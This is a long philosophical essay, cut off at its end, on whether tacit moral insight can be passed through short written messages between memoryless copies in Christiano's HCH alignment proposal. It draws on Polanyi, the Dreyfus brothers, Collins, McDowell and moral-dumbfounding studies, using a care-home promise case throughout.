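# Passing tacit moral understanding between memoryless copies through short written messages

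## What is being passed, and between whom?

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person works on a question and may put further questions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies in turn. The copies share no memories of their work and learn from one another through text. Paul Christiano (2018) proposed HCH in a short post of the same name, first published in January 2016, as a way to pin down what someone would think on careful reflection. Christiano works on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, and an AI system could take such a judgement as its target.

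The result of a multiplication fits on one line, but a moral judgment can be harder to pass on. Suppose an adult child once promised a parent never to use a care home, and the parent now needs more nursing than the child can give. One copy thinks about this for hours and comes to sense that the wrong would lie more in deciding without the parent than in breaking the promise. It has no theory of why, only a feeling of unease about leaving the parent out. Another copy, which did none of that thinking, has to pick up this understanding from a few lines of writing, if it can. Much of the case for using HCH on moral questions depends on whether this is possible.

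### How HCH works

In Christiano's definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, and its answers to him come from another imitated Hugh, and so on without end.

A reader of the post asked how the regress ever stops. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, it never does, and no one does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a way of using the machine that does end. Hugh answers the questions he can. When a question is too complicated, he splits it into smaller ones, puts each to the machine separately, and builds his answer from the replies. To prove a conjecture, for example, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and ask for those. The copy who receives the first lemma may ask for three lemmas of its own. Eventually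 a copy receives a question it can easily prove, and copies pass their proofs back up. This structure is a deliberation tree, and each node is one copy working on one question.

Vaniver also noticed that copies in separate branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, because messages go only up and down the tree, normally when a copy starts work and when it finishes. Likewise, in a moral inquiry, a copy that has seen something about promises cannot tell the copy working next to it. It can only report to the copy above, which has to pass the point on.

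Christiano wrote that HCH is easy to specify very precisely and was the best way he then knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems. His doubts concern the versions that could actually be built, since nobody can imitate Hugh perfectly. In one of them, a prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. Such a system cannot be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable, though he did not know. He was also unsure whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgement. The more guarded the person is, the weaker the system becomes and the more likely it is to reflect their interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is capable and also reflects their interests.

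A further problem, raised in the comments, is that more than one set of answers satisfies the definition if questions can lead back to themselves. Some of these sets might be terrible. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that bad solutions might exist and that someone would have to rule them out.

He was more hopeful about a large tree. When a commenter asked about ten levels of copies, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, he said the tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers (discussed below). He added that this depended on the person and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or about three million years, but no copy in it thinks for longer than a day. The commenter replied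 that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. A copy acquires fluency by working and can't get it from reading a note.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* develops much the same idea in more detail. A person spends a few days on a question with every normal tool, including friends and experiments, and can also ask an oracle any other question. Let J be the oracle and R[J] the answers the person gives with its help. If J = R[J], the oracle already returns what the person would conclude, so further reflection changes nothing. Christiano called this a reflective equilibrium.

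In the same essay he worried about who is competent to take part. A four-year-old with such an oracle would not reach reasonable views on political economy, and an adult with a few seconds per question would do no better. He thought an adult with a few days probably would reach them, because adults know to ask how they should approach a question and would have time to absorb the answer. The argument gets weaker as the thinking time shrinks, and nearly every attempt to run something like HCH with real people has to give them less than a few days.

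### Message limits, pointers and follow-up questions

The 2016 post does not limit how much Hugh may write to the machine or read from it. The earlier essay caps each question and each answer at one gigabyte, but that is well over a hundred million words of plain text, far more than a person could read or write in a few days.

The limits that matter came from later versions and from experiments. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) assumes that the work a person can do on a question grows at most polynomially with the question's length, which limits the length of the answers in the same way. This assumption is useful for proofs but doesn't set a word count. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is closer to practice. It comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can divide up a piece of thinking. Ought assumed that each worker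 had 15 minutes, so any note had to be short enough for one worker to write and another to read within that time. Some designs also keep messages short for security, because a short text has less room for anything that might corrupt its reader. A node's message budget is the most text it may read or send.

A pointer is a short reference inside a message that the reader can open or pass on unopened, which makes it possible to handle more than the budget allows. In Ought's example, no worker could read a list with a million elements, but a worker can hold a pointer to it, look at a small part and delegate the rest. Similarly, a worker can receive a book as its opening sentences and a pointer to the rest. Hubinger used pointers to distinguish two forms of HCH. In weak HCH, questions and answers are plain text of finite length. In strong HCH, they may contain pointers to any amount of text, which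 may itself contain pointers.

This greatly extends what the tree as a whole can process, but it helps any one reader less. The copy who thought about the care home could put a whole day's notes behind a pointer, but a fresh copy with fifteen minutes would still have to guess which notes to open.

Strong HCH also allows dialogue, which may be the more important difference for moral questions. A node receives an answer along with a pointer to the copy who gave it, in the state that copy had reached. The node can then send that copy a follow-up question, so the first message need not contain everything. Someone who cannot explain an unease unprompted may still know at once how to answer when a reader asks whether it would remain if the parent had agreed to the move.

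As Ought acknowledged, nobody can store a human worker's state of mind and restart from it several times. Ought instead gave the follow-up question to a different worker, along with everything the first had written down. The first worker's state of mind is lost, but the hope is that the written record brings the second to a roughly comparable one. The same trade appears elsewhere in the taxonomy. When a worker asks a sub-question and a colleague takes over once the reply is in, the first worker's unwritten thinking is lost. Ought judged this "probably acceptable" if workers could leave notes. It surely is for Ought's own example, 351 × 5019, but in the care home case it is unclear whether the notes would be adequate.

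### Reflective equilibrium needs a meeting place

The phrase Christiano used for his stable oracle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant something richer by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person begins with considered moral judgements, made when they are reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome. The person then looks for general principles that fit and extend those judgements. When the two clash, the person may revise either. For example, someone may believe that a promise binds until the other party releases you, but also feel that no one could blame a child for breaking a promise when the child's parent is in mortal danger. They then have to revise the principle or reconsider the feeling. The person reaches equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree after such revisions.

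In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes only small changes to the judgements they started with. In the wide version, they must consider many principles, the arguments for and against each, and the background theories, with everything open to revision. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it. A deliberation tree is appealing here because three million years of thought can cover more philosophy than one lifetime.

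On the encyclopedia's account, a principle has influence only through the judgements of the person deliberating, so an elegant theory that does not persuade them does not affect the equilibrium. To adjust principles and judgements to each other, somebody has to have the principle and the case in mind together and notice that they do not fit. One person thinking alone can do this without any special arrangement. In a tree, one node may be examining the principle that promises bind while another goes through cases of parents and care homes. If each sends up a clear report, the node above can compare them. But if the second node noticed something odd about the cases and did not write it down, the reports may agree, and no node will be able to tell that anything is wrong. Either one mind has to consider both the judgements and the principle, or the messages have to include enough of each for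 a third mind to notice the conflict.

Christiano's condition J = R[J] guarantees that further reflection would not change the answers. It does not guarantee that moral understanding has been passed on, because answers can be stable for bad reasons. His example was a virus, an answer that leads its reader to give the same answer to every question. A more ordinary possibility is a tree whose moral answers stay the same because no node ever considered the principle and the awkward case together.

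Felt tensions are especially likely to be lost. A felt tension is a sense that a moral view or case is not right, before the person can say why, and the unease about the care home begins as one. Rawls allowed people to discard judgements that they make with hesitation or little confidence. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reply that low confidence makes a judgement likely to fall during reflection but gives no reason to discard it beforehand. Their example is a person with far-right commitments who is also faintly drawn to vague ideas of equality and liberty. If this person discards the faint judgements first, they never find out that a principle might have supported those judgements. In a tree, any node that reports only what it is sure of applies Rawls's filter again, so a hesitant judgement can be dropped at any step upwards.

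### Only the increment has to travel

A message to a stranger about the care home would need to include a lot of background, because the stranger may think that promises to relatives hardly count, or that old people should do as their children tell them. In HCH, everyone is a copy of the same person. Each copy starts with that person's whole moral sensibility, including all the reactions and memories the person could never list, so messages don't need to include any of it.

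A fresh copy lacks only what another node has come to understand during its own deliberation. In the care-home case, the fresh copy already takes promises seriously and dislikes seeing people go behind a parent's back. The message only has to convey that the second concern matters more here than the first.

This makes the task far smaller than passing on a person's whole moral outlook, so arguments that nobody can write down a whole outlook do not settle whether HCH would work. Even a small change can be hard to write down, though. Several hours of thought may have changed which feature of the case the node notices first, and that may not go into a sentence, slight as it is compared with an entire character. Experiments with human workers are harder than HCH in this respect, because the workers are different people and their messages have to make up for differences that copies would not have.

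### A verdict, a reason, or understanding

The node that has done the thinking could send a verdict, such as "do not arrange the move yet." The next copy can act on that, or build it into a larger answer, without knowing the reason behind it. Or the node could send a reason, for instance that deciding without the parent would be a worse wrong than breaking the promise. The next copy then knows what the verdict rests on, but may not understand that reason.

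In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of the difference between knowing why an act is wrong and understanding why. A person knows why if they know that a certain reason makes the act wrong. To understand why, they must grasp the link between the reason and the wrongness. On Hills's account, this grasp consists of the abilities to follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. For the purpose of judging messages between copies, moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong that is good enough to judge new, similar cases.

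New cases show the difference. Suppose the child keeps the promise to the letter but hires a live-in nurse without asking the parent. The verdict alone doesn't cover this case, since no one is moving anywhere, but a copy with the reason will probably object, and rightly. Next, suppose the child signs the care-home contract in the morning and kindly tells the parent that evening. A copy that only partly understood the reason might accept this because the parent was part of a conversation, but one that understood it would see that the decision had been made before the conversation. Or suppose the parent has advanced dementia. Read literally, the reason no longer seems to apply, because the parent can't take part. A copy with a better grasp of the reason would ask what deciding with such a parent could still involve, and might look for what the parent used to want.

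Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, considers Hills's conception too narrow. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that a list of abilities to do with explanations and conclusions cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. The objection has some force here, because the node may have got its insight by imagining the evening when the parent finds out, and no explanation it writes later is the same as having imagined it. But the two views differ little for the purpose of testing a message, since an ability to know right from wrong would also show in verdicts on cases the person has not met before. Philosophers also dispute whether testimony can give anyone moral understanding at all. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses the view that people should use their own moral understanding instead of trusting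 what others tell them, while Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

### The retained share

It helps to have a rough measure of how much gets through. Take a set of new cases, none of which the message mentions, and put them to three copies of the same person. The first is the node that did the thinking, and its score is c. The second is a fresh copy that has read the message; its score is m. The third is a fresh copy without the message, which scores b. The retained share is the part of the first copy's advantage that the reader of the message also shows:

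retained share = (m − b) / (c − b)

Suppose there are 20 new cases about promises, parents and decisions. The node that did the thinking gets 18 right, the copy with the message gets 15, and the copy without it gets 11. The retained share of the node's advantage is (15 − 11) / (18 − 11) = 4/7, or about 57%. Both the measure and the figures are illustrative.

Subtracting b matters a great deal when the reader is a copy, because a fresh copy shares the writer's sensibility and would have got 11 cases right with no message at all. Comparing only the plain scores, 15 against 18, would credit the message with five-sixths of the writer's result, including those 11 cases. A message that added nothing would still leave the reader with 11 against the writer's 18, but the retained share would be zero. The share can be negative if the message misleads the reader, or exceed 100% if the reader takes the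 idea further than the writer did. It is undefined when c and b are equal, which means either that the long deliberation produced no increment or that the cases were the wrong ones to detect it.

With 20 cases the figure is crude. One more right answer from the reader raises the share from 57% to 71%, and one fewer lowers it to 43%. All three copies also need the same short time limit for the test, because a fresh copy with hours to spare might work out the point about the parent unaided, which would raise its score towards c regardless of the message.

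Scoring is harder still, since morality has no answer key that everyone accepts. One possible key is the person's verdict on each case after long reflection on that case alone. This key suits HCH, which is meant to capture one person's judgement, and it explains how even the node with the insight can get two cases wrong. But producing the verdicts is slow and labour-intensive, and using them as the key assumes that the person's reflection on single cases is sound.

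A reader who took only the rule "always ask the parent first" from the message might also get a good score of 15 without understanding the purpose of asking. Hills's abilities include explaining as well as judging, so a careful tester would ask for the reason along with each verdict and include cases where the rule fails, like the signed contract or the parent with dementia.

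## Why might moral understanding resist being written down?

The node that feels uneasy about the care home may fail to explain its unease for ordinary reasons, such as running out of time or lacking the right words. But some philosophers think people also know things they could not write down however long they tried. The best known of them is Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to the philosophy of science. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he built a theory around the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state is usually called tacit knowledge. Nearly all of Polanyi's examples come from perception, crafts and science, so applying his theory to morality takes a further argument.

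### Attending from the clues to the whole

A cyclist balances through a pattern of small muscular acts, usually without knowing what they are. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. The cyclist is focally aware of riding, which has their attention, and only subsidiarily aware of the muscular acts they rely on to ride. Someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching things, attending from the jerks to what the jerks mean.

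Polanyi thought people recognise faces in the same way. Almost any description of a friend would also fit millions of strangers, yet we pick the friend out at a glance. The British police of his day had slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness served only as one clue among others.

Clues can lose their meaning when attention turns to them. Polanyi (1966) observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a pianist can bring himself to a halt by concentrating on his fingers. A word repeated twenty times, with attention to the lips and tongue, turns into noise. Polanyi's explanation is that nobody can attend only to a thing while relying on it to attend to something else. The unease about the care home might rest on a remembered tone of voice, or on the thought of a suitcase packed before anyone has spoken to the parent. These details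 shape how the whole plan looks while the node is thinking about the parent. When it stops to list them for a message, they may seem trivial, because a packed suitcase is not in itself an argument against the plan.

Polanyi claimed more than that tacit knowledge is hard to describe. He pointed to an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but they did not know which syllables these were and could not correctly name them. This result alone does not show that the knowledge cannot be put into words, because the experimenters could have written the shock syllables on a card. Polanyi accepted that people can readily observe such clues once someone has identified them.

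Polanyi's stronger claim is that even a full list of the clues would leave something out. In *Personal Knowledge* he considered a surgeon's grasp of how the organs lie in the body. Suppose all bodies were identical and a student had learned a map made of a thousand thin cross-sections. The student would have data that fully determine where everything is, but would not yet know the arrangement as the surgeon does. They would still have to put the slices together in imagination, and he thought no additional slice could replace that step.

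The same holds for instructions. To correct a tilt on a bicycle, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the speed squared divided by the angle of the tilt, but nobody learns to cycle from this rule. Polanyi concluded that people must understand and apply explicit knowledge tacitly, so that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". On his account, teaching works when pupils discover by their own effort something the teacher could not tell them. A medical student learns to read X-rays this way, over weeks of looking at them beside someone who already can. A fresh copy has only the text and a short time to make that effort.

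Polanyi also conceded that taking a performance apart can deepen a person's understanding if they put it back together afterwards. Lowney's *From Science to Morality* gives the example of a pianist who practises one chord alone and then returns to the piece. Similarly, a node that writes down its reasons may lose its insight for a while and later gain a better one, provided it has time to return to the case. It would take experiments to find out whether writing does more harm than good in practice.

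In *Tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2020) doubts that Polanyi established his general claim. The cross-sections don't determine where the organs are unless they come with information about how they fit together, but with that information, Thornton sees no reason to deny that they articulate what the surgeon knows. He also doubts that recognising a thing always depends on noticing something else. People seem to recognise a colour directly, and Polanyi could only answer such cases by claiming that we are subsidiarily aware of traces in our own brains. Thornton adds that a person may be well aware of the features they rely on but have no general words for them. For example, someone may recognise their raincoat by how the sleeve meets the shoulder, and be able to point to that feature but not describe it in general terms.

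Thornton keeps a narrower idea of tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that people can demonstrate in a particular setting but cannot convey in words alone. This view seems more defensible, though it is hardly less of a problem for a deliberation tree. Pointing works when both people can see the coat, but a written message can at best describe a case in enough detail for the reader to picture it.

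### Five stages from rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave a more detailed account of how explicit rules turn into something people cannot state. They applied it to ethics in a 1990 paper and again in 1991. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages of learning, with examples from driving and chess.

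| Stage | How the person decides | Driving | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that need no experience to recognise | Changes gear at a set speed | Trades whenever the pieces won are worth more than those lost |
| Advanced beginner | Follows maxims about things that only experience teaches people to notice | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
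| Competent | Chooses a plan and looks only at what matters for it | Decides that the car is too fast for the exit ramp, then works out how to slow it | Commits to an attack and ignores losses that do not affect it |
| Proficient | Sees at once what is going on, then works out what to do | Senses on a wet bend that the speed is too high, then chooses between easing off and braking | Sees that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
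| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without thinking about it | Plays a move every five to ten seconds with little loss of quality |

The important change comes after the third stage. Competent performers have no rule for choosing a plan, so they try one and feel relief or dismay at the result. If they stay involved rather than retreat into looking for principles, these experiences gradually teach them to see situations differently.

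As evidence, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one player and the brothers give no scores, but it suggests that strong play can go on without much conscious analysis. It doesn't show whether Kaplan could have explained his moves afterwards.

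If the model is right, ethical behaviour should develop in the same way, to the extent that it is a kind of expertise. The brothers imagine a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. The child then adopts a new maxim, such as never to lie unless the truth might seriously hurt someone, but later regrets some of its results too. With enough experience, the adult tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

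According to the brothers, an expert torn between two responses that seem equally compelling puts off the decision, if possible, and gathers information until only one still seems right, rather than looking for a principle to decide between them. Even a clear intuition may come from tunnel vision, so a wise person goes back over how they came to their view and at each step dwells on something they had passed over. If the intuition survives, they talk to people who disagree. Each person tells the story that leads to their own view and tries to see the situation as the others do. They may still disagree afterward, because their past experience differs.

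A node working on the care-home question could do much of this. It could reread the plan, notice that the parent appears in it only as someone to move, and find that the plan now looks wrong. It would have more difficulty putting what it saw into a report. Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss interviews by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, in which people who relied on intuition had to say what principles justified their actions. Some answered with banalities, such as that they tried to make the world a better place. A tree that requires each node to state its principle may likewise collect sentences such as "respect your parents", which add nothing to what a fresh copy already believes.

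### Is ethics a skill of this kind?

The brothers themselves raised the most obvious objection to treating ethics as a skill, which is that ethics has no test like winning a chess game or driving round a bend without skidding. As Wright puts it in *Is Ethics a Skill?*, developing a skill takes regular feedback against a standard, and moral life may not supply that feedback.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that expert conduct in ethics is whatever accepted ethical experts do and approve of. They admit this is circular, though not viciously so. On their account, the learner's feedback is satisfaction or regret. In an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (*Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, 1996), Hubert Dreyfus conceded that there is no check outside the circle of experts. He told a story about viewers judging videos of people giving emergency resuscitation. Beginners could not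 tell who was good, competent viewers picked out other competent people, who were visibly following the rules, and only experts recognised the experts.

The story illustrates well how experts may see what others miss, but resuscitation patients also live or die, which gives everyone an independent reason to trust the experts. Without such outcomes, people who admire one another's judgement might be wise or might share a prejudice. Regret doesn't show which, because someone brought up to think that old people should do as they are told will regret the wrong things.

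The objection applies particularly to HCH, because a node that thinks about the care home for hours never sees what happens to the parent and so learns nothing from the outcome. On the brothers' account, then, those hours probably help the node make better use of the expertise the person already had, and can hardly give it new expertise.

The philosopher Julia Annas, who also compares virtue to skill, raises a different objection. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she argues that a real skill, unlike a mere knack, involves being able to explain what one does. An apprentice electrician has to learn why the wires go where they do, because copying the master's wiring won't work in a house with a different layout. In her view, virtue also develops through asking for and giving reasons.

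This fits Hills's account of moral understanding, in which the ability to explain is central, and it gives a reason to be suspicious of a node that can report only unease. But skilled people often act well without having gone through any reasons, and Annas has to explain how. Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, finds this a problem for both Annas and Dreyfus and proposes a middle position, in which skilled people use concepts when they perceive what a situation requires but cannot state everything they grasp. If so, being articulate is a matter of degree, and the node may be able to say enough to direct a reader's attention without being able to state everything that shaped its judgment.

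Other critics think that moral maturity consists in having principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed people who decide by universal ethical principles at the top of his scale of moral development. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas added a further stage, at which people act on procedural principles for reaching rational agreement through dialogue. Defenders of principle hold that a good judgement needs a justification that others can assess. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that people have to turn to universal principles to justify an action as right, and they leave room for a rational critique of a community's customs. But they deny that acting on principles is a more mature stage of the same skill.

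The care home is a fairly good case for Habermas. The node's insight, that the wrong lies in deciding without the parent, is close to a procedural principle about who must take part in a decision. The child could also say it openly to the parent and the rest of the family. A parent with advanced dementia is a harder case for him, because they can't take part in a dialogue.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

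Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers mostly treat tacit knowledge as one thing. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided it into three kinds, based on why nobody has put it into words. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, illustrates them with examples from clinical practice.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people happen to deal with one another. In Henry's example, a doctor who is running late fails to notice that a patient is annoyed. The doctor could have noticed, or the patient could have told him. People also leave things out because they don't know what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Henry imagines a rash that comes and goes with tiny changes in body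 temperature and blood antibody levels that the patient has no way to report. Collins's standard case is balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can describe the physics, but riders can't use the description fast enough to balance.

Collective tacit knowledge is part of a way of life, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes more than balance, because the rider has to know what a driver's glance or hesitation means in that city. Collins doubted that anyone could make such knowledge fully explicit. Much of morality seems to be knowledge of this kind, including a sense of when silence is tactful and when it is deceitful. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) use earlier work by Collins and Robert Evans to argue that moral judgement is a widely shared expertise, held by laypeople as well as philosophers.

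A moral insight may contain all three kinds, but only the kind in the *increment* matters for a message. The collective part is large, but the person learned it long before the tree began, so every copy already has it. It becomes an obstacle only if the question concerns a community the person has never lived in, and in that case more copies won't help.

The node can in principle put the relational part into words. Perhaps it never mentioned that the parent was absent from the planning because it had come to take this for granted. A reader's question would bring it out, which is one reason to value the dialogue that strong HCH allows. The somatic part is harder to pass on. Hours of thought may have changed what the node notices first, much as practice changes what a radiologist sees in an X-ray. A message can describe this change, but the reader may need to repeat some of the thinking to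 change in the same way. Nobody knows how a typical moral insight divides between the two parts, and Collins's categories offer little guidance because he developed them mainly through studies of scientists.

### Uncodifiable, or just long?

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone writes down their moral rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even if their views haven't changed, because the rules never fully captured those views. McDowell thought a virtuous person has a sensitivity to what matters in each situation that no list of principles can replace.

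He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to continue number series by adding 2. Past 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and sincerely believes he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can repeat the explanation, but the pupil may misunderstand it in the same way each time. If following even "add 2" depends on the learner finding the same continuation natural as the teacher does, then following "don't decide without the parent" surely does too.

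In a passage that Thornton discusses, McDowell holds that people who share enough simply understand each other, so a listener doesn't always have to guess the essential part of an explanation. He thinks it disastrous to suppose that a gap always separates a rule from its correct application. His argument therefore counts against a moral code that would work for any reader, but much less against a remark from one copy to another.

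Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that the actions people call right must share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. People learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, mostly in ways that others can follow. Without such a pattern, the examples would give them no basis for doing this. A follower of McDowell may answer that only someone who shares the moral outlook can see what right acts have in common. But the learner has to acquire that outlook from somewhere, which makes it hard to believe that there is no describable pattern.

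Even if the three are right, the description may be far too long for a message. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features of a case can matter, such as whether there was a promise or whether the parent is in danger. That makes 2^20 possible cases, or just over a million. A moral outlook that judges each case right or wrong is then one of 2^1,048,576 possible outlooks. A 300-word message has about 1,800 characters, and there are fewer than 2^9,000 different texts of that length made only of letters and spaces. Almost all the outlooks therefore cannot have a 300-word description, although one could describe any of them by listing about a million verdicts.

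People's real moral outlooks are not arbitrary patterns, though, and nobody learns them from a million cases. If a person picked up a distinction from 200 examples, those examples would adequately describe it to any reader who generalises from them in the same way, but not to one who generalises differently, like Wittgenstein's pupil. The length of an adequate description therefore depends on the reader as well as the pattern. The increment, which is only a change to an outlook, may also need far fewer words than the whole outlook.

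Even a message long enough to describe a moral pattern completely might not convey an understanding of it. In Polanyi's example of the surgeon, a thousand cross-sections may describe the body completely and still leave the student unable to operate. With enough patience, a reader of the moral description could likewise look up the right verdict on every case without understanding any of them.

### What each view predicts for the care home

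These views lead to different expectations about how a fresh copy that has read a short message about the parent will judge new cases, such as the live-in nurse, the contract signed in the morning and the parent with dementia.

If Polanyi is right, the reader's effort matters as much as the writer's. A list of the details behind the unease will not help a copy much if it reads the list quickly and answers. The same list should preserve more of the understanding the more time the copy has to imagine the whole situation.

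Jackson, Pettit and Smith give reason to expect that a longer message can convey more, as long as the node's new verdicts follow some pattern. Their argument doesn't rule out conveying the whole pattern, but it also doesn't show that fifteen minutes of reading will be enough. McDowell would expect any list of rules, however long, to eventually fail on some case, as "always ask the parent first" does on the signed contract. He could still expect a brief remark to work for a copy, since the copy shares the sensibility needed to understand it.

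If the message fails, Collins's categories suggest letting the reader question the writer to find out why. If a few exchanges bring the reader's verdicts on the new cases close to the writer's, the missing knowledge was relational and the first message left it out. If the reader can repeat everything the writer says but still sees nothing wrong with the contract, the missing knowledge is probably closer to somatic.

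Annas and the Dreyfus brothers disagree most sharply about a node that is almost out of time and can report only its unease. On Annas's view, the node does not yet understand the case and should try to find the reason before anyone relies on its verdict. A defender of principles, such as Habermas, would agree and would want a reason the parent could also accept. The Dreyfus brothers would expect a node asked for a reason to produce a rule fit for a beginner. They would have it describe how it came to see the plan differently, perhaps starting with the packed suitcase, and let the next copy look for itself.

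## What is lost when people put a moral intuition into words?

Suppose the node that feels uneasy about the care home has ten minutes left to write its message. It is uneasy because the family is deciding without the parent, but it has not yet put this into words. It may write only that the plan feels wrong. It may give a false reason for its unease, such as that promises should be kept, and sincerely believe it. Or it may start with whatever is easy to write about, such as the fees and the quality of the nursing, and find after a page that the plan no longer bothers it.

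Some of these failures do more damage than others. A reader who learns only that the plan feels wrong still knows to look for a problem, but one who gets the false reason has no cause to look further, and may approve of hiring a live-in nurse behind the parent's back because that keeps the promise. If the node lost its unease by writing about it, even a follow-up question may not bring the insight back. Psychologists have evidence on all of these failures, though the best-known studies of people changing their minds by writing used jam and faces, not moral questions.

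### Following a principle without being able to state it

To know what an explanation leaves out, an experimenter has to know what the judgement depended on. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) worked this out using pairs of stories that differ in one respect. In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The collision slows the boxcar and saves five people further along the track. In the other, Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge. Anyone who consistently judges acts like Frank's more harshly is giving weight to physical contact, whatever reason they offer.

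Two more stories test other principles. Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, so comparing him with Evan shows whether people think harm by action is worse than harm by omission. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also drops the man in front of the boxcar. Comparing him with Evan shows whether people think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a foreseen side effect.

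The researchers analysed answers from 332 visitors to a website, who rated 32 stories on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. In all 18 pairs the average ratings differed in the direction the principles predict, and in 17 the difference was statistically significant. The researchers then showed people up to five pairs that they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The 526 usable explanations varied a great deal with the principle, and one explanation could fall under several headings:

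| What the explanation contained | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| A reason that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| A denial that the stories differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| A claimed slip, or facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People were not simply bad at explaining themselves, since the format was the same throughout and some stories appeared in pairs of more than one type. The result also held after the researchers controlled for the difference between the two ratings in each pair. They concluded that the intention principle probably works as unconscious, or at least inexpressible, knowledge. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied this principle in a large web sample in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*,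 and again most people failed to give a reason that could account for their judgements.

In the contact pairs, by contrast, people often found the right difference and then rejected it. One wrote that they had been fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now." Perhaps they were right to reject it, since it is hard to see why touching the victim should matter. But a consideration that someone can't defend in a few minutes may be either a prejudice or the most important thing they have noticed. A node might notice that part of its unease came from the smell of the care home's corridor and sensibly leave that out, but it might also cut the point about the parent because the parent would only have said no.

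These participants had an easier task than the node. They saw a contrasting story next to the first, which practically points to the relevant difference, whereas the node has one case unless it invents another. They also had to name the difference but not explain why it mattered, and on Hills's account naming it would be well short of understanding. But they were volunteers working through a long web questionnaire, and some might have found the intention principle with an hour to think.

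Even the 81% figure does not show that people reasoned from the action principle when they made their judgements, because they could have worked it out when asked. This hardly matters for a message, because the reader can use a reason that correctly describes what the judgement depends on, whenever the writer thought of it.

### Having no reason, or not giving it

Some people stubbornly keep to a moral judgement while puzzled to find that they have no reasons for it, according to *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a Lund University report that was never peer reviewed. Haidt later used such cases as a central argument for his view that moral judgements come from intuition and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

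The experiment had a final sample of only 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued against whatever reason a student gave for condemning them. Only 20% of the students accepted the siblings' conduct at the start, and 32% did at the end. According to manuscript passages quoted in the lecture slides *What is moral dumbfounding?*, 23 students said at some point that they could not explain their view of the siblings. Only two said so about the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. The contrast suggests that the students could defend a moral judgement when the story gave them reasons to cite. But as Cillian McHugh's thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* points out, the report never states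 how many students were counted as dumbfounded.

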